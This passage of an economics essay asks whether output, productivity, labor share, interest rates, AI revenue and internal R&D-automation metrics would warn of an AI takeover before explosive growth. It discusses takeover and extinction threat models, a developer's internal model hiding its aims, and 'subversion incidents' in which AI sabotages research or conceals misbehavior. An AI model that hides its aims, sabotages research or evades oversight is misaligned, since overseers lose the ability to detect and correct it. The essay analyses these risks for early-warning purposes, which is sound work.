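Official data suggest that *s* is slightly higher. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.6 points for annual US labor productivity growth as first published, and 1.5 points after revision. These figures compare one year's average with the next, which smooths out some variation. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich) reports a standard deviation of nearly 4 points for annualized quarterly growth. If quarters were independent, averaging four of them would give an *s* of about 2.

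| Rise in trend growth | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 1.6 | *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9 years | 10 years | 16 years |
| 3 points | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 points | 33 days | 37 days | 58 days |

These waits are optimistic. The formula assumes that analysts know the old trend exactly, that the new one starts all at once on a known date, and that each year's noise is independent of the next year's. It also gives only an even chance of detection by the date shown, because noise will keep the average below the threshold half the time. For an 84% chance, the waits are a little more than twice as long. With *s* = 1.5, a 1-point rise would take 20 years to detect and a 10-point rise about two and a half months.

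Noise in growth figures is correlated across quarters during recessions and recoveries, when growth can be unusual for several quarters in a row. US output grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened after the pandemic closures. Analysts also need to know why output is rising, so that they don't mistake a rebound like this for the start of explosive growth.

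### How long economists took to notice past shifts

US productivity growth averaged close to 3% a year until 1973, about 1.5% until the mid-1990s, and then about 3% again for roughly a decade. Economists were slow to recognize both changes. Edge and colleagues report that the president's Council of Economic Advisers put the long-run trend at 2.8% in 1970, still expected 2.4% in 1974, and didn't lower its estimate to 1.5% until 1979. The average professional forecast rose only from 1.6% at the start of 1995 to 1.7% four years later. It then jumped to 2.4% in 2000, after further strong growth and a major revision of past data.

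Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduced these forecasts well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate).

Each year, forecasters in effect moved their estimates 11.5% of the way toward the latest figure. At that pace, their estimates take almost six years to reflect half of a permanent change. If growth rose by 10 percentage points, however, the same rate of adjustment would raise their estimates by more than a point in the first year, about as much as the whole 1990s recovery did. They would probably react faster than that, because a rule that fits small changes would soon be clearly wrong in an economy growing at 12%.

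Other data can shorten the wait. Kahn and Rich's model combines productivity with workers' pay and household consumption, which tend to follow the same long-run trend. Using only the data available at the time, it would have detected the 1990s acceleration within two years. The formula above gives four years for a shift of that size, from 1.3% to 2.9%, with *s* = 1.6. Kahn and Rich's technical paper, *Tracking the new economy*, found that productivity data alone provided too little evidence of such shifts.

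They designed the model after the 1990s, though, and it did less well later. In November 2006 it still indicated strong trend growth, whereas Goto and colleagues, with many more years of data, estimate that the trend had been falling since about 2000. AI could also break the relationship the model depends on. If AI replaced workers, productivity might rise quickly while pay stagnated, and the model could classify a lasting acceleration as temporary.

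Faster and more accurate statistics would help only modestly. Goto and colleagues estimate that a full set of figures for a given year, including all later revisions, removes only about 30% of the uncertainty about that year's productivity trend. Most of the remaining uncertainty can be resolved only with growth data from later years. Their estimates usually detect a shift in the trend a few years late and sometimes show false shifts around recessions.

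A jump to explosive growth would be much easier to recognize. If GDP is about as noisy as productivity, a 10-percentage-point rise in growth would put the first full quarter about two and a half standard deviations above the old trend. A second such quarter would leave little doubt, and the BEA would publish its data about seven months after the acceleration began. In Christiano's model of AI output tripling every year, faster growth would be clear about two years before the first one-year doubling of output began.

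Analysts would notice explosive growth soon after it began. But AI adoption could take years to produce such growth, and the dispute is mainly about whether AI could take control during those years.

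## What output, productivity and labor share show at the end of 2026

AI systems became far more capable in 2025 and 2026, and official statistics now cover most of that period. US growth has been ordinary, data center spending has been enormous, and workers' share of income has fallen to a record low. In 2021, an economist suggested which statistics should change if AI were about to transform the economy.

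### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", after which progress in computing and AI would make growth keep accelerating. He concluded that it was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the six signs he proposed.

One sign is that capital, such as machines and software, can easily replace labor. Most of the others depend on it. Suppose capital receives 40% of income, and the amount of capital per worker then rises 100-fold. In a standard model, what happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor:

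| Elasticity | Output per worker | Capital's share of income afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 0.7% |
| 2 | 21 times | 87% |

Below 1, workers are the bottleneck, so nearly all income goes to them. Above 1, output keeps rising as firms build more machines.

Nordhaus therefore also looked for accelerating productivity and a rising capital share. Capital should grow faster than output, because an economy that can run on machines keeps accumulating them. Computers and software should make up more of the capital stock, because they replace the workers. Official accounts should increasingly understate productivity growth, because they record new digital products poorly.

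The Stanford lab tracks productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It left out the ease of replacing workers and unrecorded productivity growth because regular, reliable estimates are hard to get. It also left out the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. The ratio would rise if firms installed many machines before automation raised output much, but it could fall later as each machine produced more.

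### The Transformation Tracker

The lab added other series to these, for a total of 12. It chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators, so its Transformation Tracker is a lagging indicator by design. These were its readings on July 1, 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
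| Labor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Real interest rates | Mild |
| Capital share of income | Strong |
| Capital share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral |
| Capital share along the supply chain, highest of any industry | Neutral |
| Computing and similar equipment as a share of all business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong |
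| Energy consumption growth | Neutral |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild |

Neither of the supply-chain measures has been rising. These measures trace spending on a product back through every supplier. Suppose a laptop sells for $1,000. The manufacturer pays $200 to its workers, keeps $200 as a return on its capital and spends $600 on parts. The suppliers pay $150 of that $600 to their workers and keep $450. Capital then receives $650 of the $1,000, a share of 65%. At 100%, machines could make more machines with no human labor, which is close to what Cotra means by a self-sufficient AI population.

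To rate an indicator, the lab asks how unusual its recent values would be if nothing had changed. It fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how far the indicator tends to stray from the line and for how long. It uses these estimates to simulate many alternative histories, refits the line to each one to allow for error in the estimated trend, and simulates the years after 2019. It then ranks the latest one-year average of the real data among the simulated averages. The 95th percentile or higher counts as strong evidence, the 80th to 95th as mild, and the 20th or lower as contradictory.

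This makes the tracker much more sensitive than a threshold of 30% growth, but it also produces some false alarms. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, growth about 2.5 points above the baseline in a single year would count as strong evidence. If nothing had changed and the 12 indicators were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one strong reading and a 12% chance of at least two.

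Older trends could explain the two strong readings more simply, though, because the simulations after 2019 center on the trend's level in 2010, not on its continuation. For example, a share that kept rising by 0.3 points a year from 1997, with random variation of about one point, would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026 and would count as very strong evidence. The lab chose this design because it regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself. But it also notes that both strong indicators are continuing their historical upward trends, so neither reading is a sign that something changed when generative AI arrived.

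An earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker rated real interest rates as neutral and gave everything else the same rating as the later version. Trammell, who works on the project, wrote in the earlier version that the macroeconomic data still showed little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

### Output and productivity in the third quarter of 2026

More recent official figures look stronger, and they have been revised upward:

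| Third quarter of 2026 | First estimate | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP, annual rate | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Output per hour, annual rate | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Output per hour, change over the year | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The GDP figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1% between the second and third quarters. The 2.1% productivity figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and the other productivity figures come from its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8.

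The 4.9% growth in output per hour was the fastest for any quarter since 2020. But quarterly productivity growth is so noisy that this is less than one standard deviation above the average of 2.2% since 1947, and growth over the whole year was close to that average. GDP growth swings just as much. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) lists rates of 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025, 4% for the second and 0.2% for the fourth. In a late-November forecast cited in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026), GDP growth slows to 2.9% in the last quarter of 2026.

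Output per hour at nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0% over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about twice the rate for nonfarm business as a whole. In manufacturing it fell by 0.1%. The corporate figure may turn out to have been an early sign of an acceleration if revisions leave it roughly unchanged and the next few years look similar, but one year of data is too little to tell.

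### Growth from building data centers

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because building data centers is itself economic activity. In 2025 several prominent commentators thought this spending was responsible for most US growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) quotes the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that information processing equipment and software made up 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of that year.

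Imports do not count toward GDP, however. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $75 million on imported servers, GDP rises by $25 million. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy found that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting technology imports, but only 0.3 points after. Over the first nine months of 2025, technology investment net of imports accounted for about 20% of growth, less than consumer spending did.

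They also say that figure could be too low, because statisticians may misclassify some servers as everyday inputs instead of investment and may miss income that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad. The technology sector accounted for about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025 when growth is measured by what industries produce rather than by what buyers spend, but that sector includes much more than AI.

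Economists still disagree about how much of the extra spending goes to imports. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, assumes 75% and says, based on trade data, that the share could be higher. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, put it at about half, according to a summary in the Chinese financial press (金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026)). By the third quarter of 2026, the spending Furman counts was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Before any knock-on effects, that adds about 0.3% to GDP if 75% goes to imports, and 0.65% if half does. Spread over the time since the boom began in mid-2024, this is about 0.15 to 0.3 points of extra growth a year, so the disagreement matters little for anyone watching for explosive growth.

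Furman ran the buildout through the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, which also accounts for the buildout's effect on interest rates, and again got about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to 0.6%. In the same model, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year if the construction boom ended and AI companies' share prices fell back. That could happen while AI systems kept improving, which would mislead anyone using growth to gauge AI capability.

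Finished data centers can also add to GDP by renting out computing. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of leading AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, with running costs of $0.2 million. Sales of computing to consumers and foreign customers add directly to GDP. So does computing that an AI company rents to train a new model, because national accounts treat research as investment. GDP can therefore rise because AI companies are developing AI, even if no other business has become more efficient.

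### Growth from using AI

Evidence that AI is making the rest of the economy more productive is much weaker. Furman thinks a small effect has begun, visible "if you squint", but calls the signs debatable. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that the effects on productivity and employment have been small so far, but they expect large and persistent productivity gains eventually.

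US productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects earlier causes. By the detection formula, establishing a rise of 0.8 points would take about 16 years of data, whatever the cause.

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas disagrees. He had thought that the gains found in studies of individual firms and workers were not yet reaching the national figures. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to those figures, he wrote that they were showing signs of AI. The third-quarter revisions were also upward, but neither revision shows that AI was the cause.

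Infrequent use of AI would explain a small effect. More than 40% of American workers used it at work by early 2026, but only about 10% used it every day, according to 金融界's report on the Federal Reserve paper. If AI made those daily users 10% more productive, national output per hour would rise by 1%. Spread over three years, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from noise in the data.

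Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about 20%, in a Census Bureau survey, to 78%, depending on the sample, the weighting and the wording of the question. Most adopters use it for a few functions, such as IT or marketing, and relatively few use it in research and development. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives and also found widespread but shallow adoption. Measured productivity gains lagged behind those the executives perceived.

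The clearest sign in the labor market is among young workers. One study cited in the Federal Reserve paper found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than laying workers off. If these young workers made up 2% of all employment, a 16% fall would reduce the total by only 0.3%, so a large effect on one group can barely change the aggregate.

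### The labor share as a signal

The labor share looks like the most alarming of the main aggregates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, a record low. On a different measure, employee compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from domestic production. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) says 2026 is on track to be the first year this share falls below half since records began in 1929.

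This is what one would expect to see if AI were replacing workers, but most of the decline came long before generative AI:

| Nonfarm business sector | Labor share |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Most of the period since 2010 | 54–57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives the figures for 1960, the period since 2010 and early 2026, and *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives the one for 2000. Labor share has fallen 11 points since 2000, but during the 2010s it was usually already seven to ten points below its 2000 level. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve also dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

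The labor share fell a full point between the first and third quarters of 2026, which is fast. But revisions could erase part of that fall, and the fall is smaller than the gaps between definitions. The Anthropic Institute's model, for example, uses a starting labor share of 60%, about ten points above compensation's share of gross domestic income. Such gaps arise partly because gross income includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment. If that were a sixth of the total, 49.6% of gross income would be about 60% of what remained. Definitions also differ in whether they include government employees and in how they treat the self-employed, whose earnings are partly pay and partly profit.

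Even on a single definition, labor share can fall without any automation. It equals labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output. If a firm pays $60 in wages to make something it sells for $100, then raises the price to $110, its labor share drops from 60% to 54.5%. In the year to the third quarter, US labor costs per unit rose by 1.8%, but the share fell because prices rose faster. Wider profit margins would produce that result, and so would firms automating work and keeping the savings.

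A change in the mix of industries has a similar effect. Suppose cloud computing companies pay 20% of their income to workers and all other businesses pay 70%. If cloud computing grows from 5% to 10% of the economy, the national labor share falls from 67.5% to 65%, even though no firm has replaced any workers.

The AI boom could well be doing both. Demand from data centers has pushed up the price of memory chips, and the companies that sell chips and computing employ few workers relative to their income. The boom could therefore lower the labor share even if AI never did anybody's job.

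The opposite error, taking a stable labor share as evidence that AI is not yet dangerously capable, would be worse for a warning system. If an AI company with 5,000 employees automated all its own research, as in the earlier example, and each employee had earned ten times the average wage, the national labor share would fall by less than 0.02 percentage points.

### The record beside AI's capability gains

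AI progressed quickly while the aggregates hardly changed. Output per hour grew by 2.4% in a year. Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that new models complete increasingly long software tasks, and they mention AI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize.

AI can therefore improve enormously without changing the trends in output, productivity or labor share, so ordinary growth is no reason to think that AI progress has stalled. This pattern is much weaker evidence about whether an AI takeover would come before explosive growth. An AI that can solve famous mathematical problems may still be unable to seize power, and neither a takeover nor explosive growth has happened, so we can't observe their order.

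Everyone in the dispute could also have expected this growth in 2026. Moll and Imas expect growth to stay moderate anyway, and Kokotajlo expects slow adoption. In Christiano's model where AI output triples every year, AI adds only about 0.8 points to growth in the year ending four years before the first one-year doubling begins. If the world economy were at that stage at the end of 2026, AI would be adding about seven points by the end of 2028. Analysts would notice that quickly, but less than a year would then remain in the three-year period in which Christiano now sees a high risk of takeover.

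## Interest rates, company values and AI revenue as earlier signals

Official statistics record past activity, but bond and share prices also reflect what investors expect. If enough investors became convinced today that AI would transform the economy in five years, these prices would move today, before firms adopted the technology or official statistics showed any effect. The economist Basil Halperin draws this distinction in *Basil Halperin*, an interview with Benzell and Fradkin. Interest rates would move early because they depend on expected growth, whereas wages would fall only once AI could replace workers. Market prices can still mislead, because they reflect only what investors believe.

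### Why riches and extinction would both raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what lenders earn after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, 2023) argue that it would rise sharply if investors expected transformative AI, whether or not the AI was aligned. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or dead soon, and when they save less, there is less money to lend and borrowers have to offer higher interest.

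The argument rests on a standard formula, the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written as a separate term, it is roughly

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion coefficient × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction.

Impatience is the return people want just for waiting. Growth means growth in consumption per person. The aversion coefficient measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With a coefficient of 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

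Suppose impatience is 1% and the coefficient on growth is 1. If people expect 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If they expect 30% growth and no risk, it is 31%. A rate of 11% could mean that they expect 10% growth and no risk, or 2% growth and an 8% risk of extinction every year. We therefore can't tell from the rate alone whether people expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

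The last term also covers only takeovers that kill everyone. If people expected AI to take control but leave them alive and poorer, with their savings intact, they would want to save more, and the interest rate would fall. Uncertainty about growth also lowers the rate, because people save as a precaution. With a coefficient of 1, uncertainty with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would lower the rate by 2 points.

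### How large the signal would be

Even a frightening forecast may have little effect on long-term rates. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within three years and otherwise expect 2% growth. A bond that pays out later is then worth 10% less to them. Spread over 30 years, that loss adds only about 0.4 points to the yearly rate:

| Chance of extinction within three years | 3-year real rate | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
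|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 30% | 10.4% | 5.4% |

A chance of explosive growth would similarly raise the 30-year rate, because a bond's payout would mean little to people who had become enormously rich. Rates on shorter bonds respond more to near-term danger, but central banks also influence them more. Halperin recommends looking at rates for several maturities, from one to 30 years.

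On March 31, 2026, Basil Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the 30-year real rate in the United States was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He concluded that investors did not expect growth of 30% in the next ten years, or perhaps even the next 20. In July, the Stanford tracker rated real rates as only mild evidence of transformation.

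If the formula is roughly right, investors in March also put the chance of extinction within three years well below 50%, since a 50% chance would have meant a 30-year rate of about 5.4%. A 10% chance is much harder to rule out, because ordinary changes in monetary policy or government borrowing can also move the rate by 0.4 points. These readings came before the alarming forecasts of November 2026.

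### Do rates respond to expected growth?

Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of their argument on surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries over about 30 years. Where they could, they took real rates from inflation-linked bonds, and elsewhere they subtracted forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. In the November 2023 version of the paper, a rise of 1 percentage point in expected ten-year growth went with a rise of 0.2 to 1 point in the ten-year real rate, and the average estimate was 0.53. The June 2026 version also finds a positive relationship, according to Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

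If real rates rise by 0.53 percentage points for each point of expected growth, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% would add about 1.6 points to real rates. Long-term rates rose by about twice as much after their pandemic low, and Halperin thinks this was probably because central banks were fighting inflation. A rise in expected growth to 30% would add about 15 points, which would be obvious. But that estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, since Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than 10% of the variation in rate changes.

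The evidence on extinction is less direct. When a new AIDS therapy in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the theory, but they concern how people respond to the prospect of their own death, not everyone's. Someone who feared extinction might plan only for the futures in which humanity survives, and save as usual.

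Andrews and Farboodi looked at AI news directly. Good news about AI progress apparently lowered interest rates, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. They examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around the 17 dates when the median forecast for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier.

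This result is unlikely to be pure chance. The main test compared the 17 releases with randomly chosen dates in the same years, and the random dates produced results this strong at most about 4% of the time. A more cautious test put that figure at 3% for the weeks closest to the releases and 12% for a longer period.

A formula like the one above, with a coefficient of 2, implies that the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these changes would add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points respectively, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large. A change in extinction risk can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds in the same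 proportion, and their relative price also changed.

Rates could also fall for other reasons while investors expect faster growth. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to near zero. In this kind of model, the gains from AI go mainly to people who own risky assets. People who hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more. Rich households also save a larger share of their gains, which adds to the supply of savings. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the cost of insuring against a US default hardly changed around the releases, which counts against their explanation.

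Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In its model, a household's share of AI labor depends on how wealthy it is when transformative AI arrives. Households compete for wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%. When plausible models predict opposite effects on interest rates, a modest change in rates is poor evidence of what investors expect from AI.

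New products also complicate the link between expected growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI keeps creating new goods, like the life-extending treatment in Trammell's example, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich people became. Expected growth would then give people no reason to save less, though expected extinction still would.

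### Whether investors would see it coming

In their original January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish offered two explanations for low long-term interest rates. Either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Low rates are reassuring only if the first explanation is right.

Halperin responds to the charge that traders are uninformed by arguing that the best-informed people have the most to gain from trading. He thinks of asset prices as roughly an average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth. But then a small group that is right has little influence on prices. If investors with 2% of all wealth expect 30% growth and the rest expect 2%, the average is 2.6%. If interest rates rise one point for each point of expected growth, that adds only about half a point. Fradkin suspected that rates would be a late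 indicator because other economic statistics would probably change before enough investors were convinced.

Traders may also be unable to profit from correctly forecasting human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. They could still profit earlier by betting that rates will rise, but only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 5.75%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose 58% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would profit. If an AI takeover would surprise most investors, the few who foresee it have little reason to bet on it, and rates would stay low until it happened.

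Many other forces affect interest rates. According to _What Next for r*?_ (Rachel, 2025), shifts in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the underlying real rate in advanced economies by about 5 percentage points over half a century. Heavy public borrowing and borrowing by AI companies both push rates up. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion, and a Reuters columnist described a growing consensus in 2026 that AI investment would raise the underlying rate. Rates could therefore rise because companies are building data centers, even if nobody expects explosive growth.

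Halperin replied that growth of 30% would outweigh all of this. He treated the rate as a sanity check on the most extreme short-term forecasts and said that even an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. He declined to turn interest rates into probabilities, though he said a rise of one more percentage point would surprise him. His own forecast, based mainly on other evidence, included a 10–15% chance of things "getting really crazy" before 2030. A very high real rate would therefore be a serious warning, but the present rate doesn't rule out considerable danger.

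### The market value of AI companies

Kokotajlo's preferred proxy, the market value of AI companies, has clear advantages over world output. Investors can see it every trading day, and it covers some of the firms most likely to build dangerous AI. It also reflects expected profits. If investors come to expect a company's annual profit to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion over five years, its shares rise now, even though the extra profit would be less than 0.1% of world output when it arrived.

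Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Chow and colleagues point out that shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone, so a growing danger could cancel out the effect of growing profits. A company might also build transformative AI and earn little from it, because it had promised to give away profits above some limit or a government took it over. If the company had not sold shares to the public, its success might not show up in the stock market.

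Faster growth can even lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. Suppose the coefficient is 2, impatience is 1% and a share pays $1 next year. If its payments and the whole economy grow by 2% a year forever, the interest rate is 5% and the share is worth 1 / (0.05 − 0.02), or about $33. If expected growth doubles to 4%, the rate rises to 9% and the share is worth 1 / (0.09 − 0.04), or $20. The market as a whole might therefore fall on news of faster growth, though an AI company's shares could still rise if its profits grew much faster than the economy.

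Investors may also buy AI shares as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, models investors who buy AI shares because they fear that AI will take away their income. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this happens. One share always pays $100, and another pays $1,000 if people lose their income to AI and nothing otherwise. Both pay $100 on average. But if a dollar is worth three times as much to people who have lost their income, the second share sells for 2.5 times the price of the first. A high valuation can therefore reflect fear of losing income as well as expected profit.

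Prices can also react to weak arguments. In February 2026 an essay by Citrini, written as if from June 2028, described AI wiping out white-collar jobs and with them consumer spending. It went viral, and the stock market fell at about the same time, though it isn't certain that the essay was the cause. Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look, but he wasn't convinced that the essay's economic argument was coherent. However, Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 index and the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved no differently around model releases than around random dates.

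Kokotajlo is probably right that company values are a better guide than world output to how important AI is becoming, but they are a less reliable guide to who has it and what it can do. If several companies released equally good models, competition could cut their profits and share prices even as powerful AI spread. If a government kept the best system secret, as in one of his scenarios, share prices might not reflect it.

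### AI revenue and computing investment

Revenue measures how much customers pay for AI now, so it depends less on anyone's forecast. It can also grow enormously before output changes. Halperin said in March 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in the previous year. If a company with $10 billion of revenue grew tenfold in each of the next two years, its accounts would show a hundredfold increase to $1 trillion, which is still less than 1% of world output.

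AI revenue can fall while use rises. If a developer cuts its prices by 90% and customers use eight times as much, its revenue drops by 20%. When a developer uses AI to do its own research, its accounts show the cost of the computing but no revenue from that use.

Spending on data centers and chips comes earlier still, because companies must build capacity before they can use it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest firms' investment exceeded their earnings from operations for the first time, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. The Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of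 $7.6 trillion of AI investment over five years, or about $1.5 trillion a year.

Sums like these imply that the firms expect large profits. If the five firms invest $760 billion in 2026, the equipment lasts five years and they want a 10% return, that year's investment has to bring in about $200 billion a year. Wachter and Wachter argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion. Managers may be too optimistic, though, or may invest mainly for fear of falling behind. The totals also don't show how much of the computing will serve customers and how much will train new models or run automated researchers. And if better software alone can speed up AI research, as Forethought thinks possible, developers might build a dangerous system without new data centers.

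Share prices, revenue and investment don't measure whether AI is aligned, and they don't directly measure the ability of unreleased models. A developer's newest internal model could be much better at AI research than any model on sale while also hiding its aims. Revenue would still come from older models and the chips would already be in place, so neither revenue nor investment need change. If the company then announced what the new model could do, its shares would probably rise, because investors could value its abilities without knowing its aims.

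## Direct measures of AI capability and of automated AI research

A developer can test a new model's capabilities during training and see how much of the company's own research the model is doing. It can do both before the model has affected anything outside the company, without waiting for other businesses to adopt the model or for statisticians to compile the national accounts.

In the timing test's slow-adoption example, AI able to speed up growth appeared at the start of 2026, the point of no return came in 2029, and a response based on output was complete three years after that. If the developer had recognized the capability within three months, and people had still needed a year to respond, they would have finished in spring 2027, almost two years before the point of no return.

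Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. The participants disagreed about how likely an explosion in AI capabilities was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and worth preparing for. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside them. Only measurements made inside the companies would give early warning of such an acceleration.

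### Measuring the automation of research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Five involve experiments on AI systems. The other nine use surveys or company records, so developers would hold most of the data, though outsiders can estimate some of it, such as headcount from LinkedIn. The last column gives the paper's rating of how sensitive the information is.

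| Metric | What it counts | How it could mislead | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Bigger training runs also raise it | Moderate |
| Use of computing | Computing for training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | More efficient agents need less computing | High |
| Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority, and how their performance varies | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy | Moderate to high |
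| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, experiments and checking AI's work | Software can't record thinking away from the screen | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds them up | People misjudge their own productivity | Low |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Researchers may understate it | High |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules | Moderate to high |
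| Defects | Errors in AI-generated code and analyses, by level of human review | Reviewers may miss unfamiliar kinds of error | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehavior | AI may evade detection | Moderate to high |

The capital share shows why Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on research staff and $6 billion on computing, a capital share of 75%. If it replaces half the staff with AI agents that use $1 billion of computing, the share rises to 87.5%. The share also rises to 87.5% if the developer instead keeps all its staff and spends another $8 billion on training runs. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the extra computing went to agents or to training.

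Headcount might even rise just before a company stops needing human researchers. Until AI can do all of the research, people who do the remaining parts become more valuable, so the company might hire more of them.

Several of the metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. If AI is making more of the important decisions and reviewers are finding more errors in its work, the gap is probably widening. Output, share prices and AI revenue contain almost no information about the gap. Subversion incidents are even more closely related to the danger because they can be direct evidence that AI is pursuing aims its developers did not intend, although a confused system or an ambiguous instruction can produce similar behavior.

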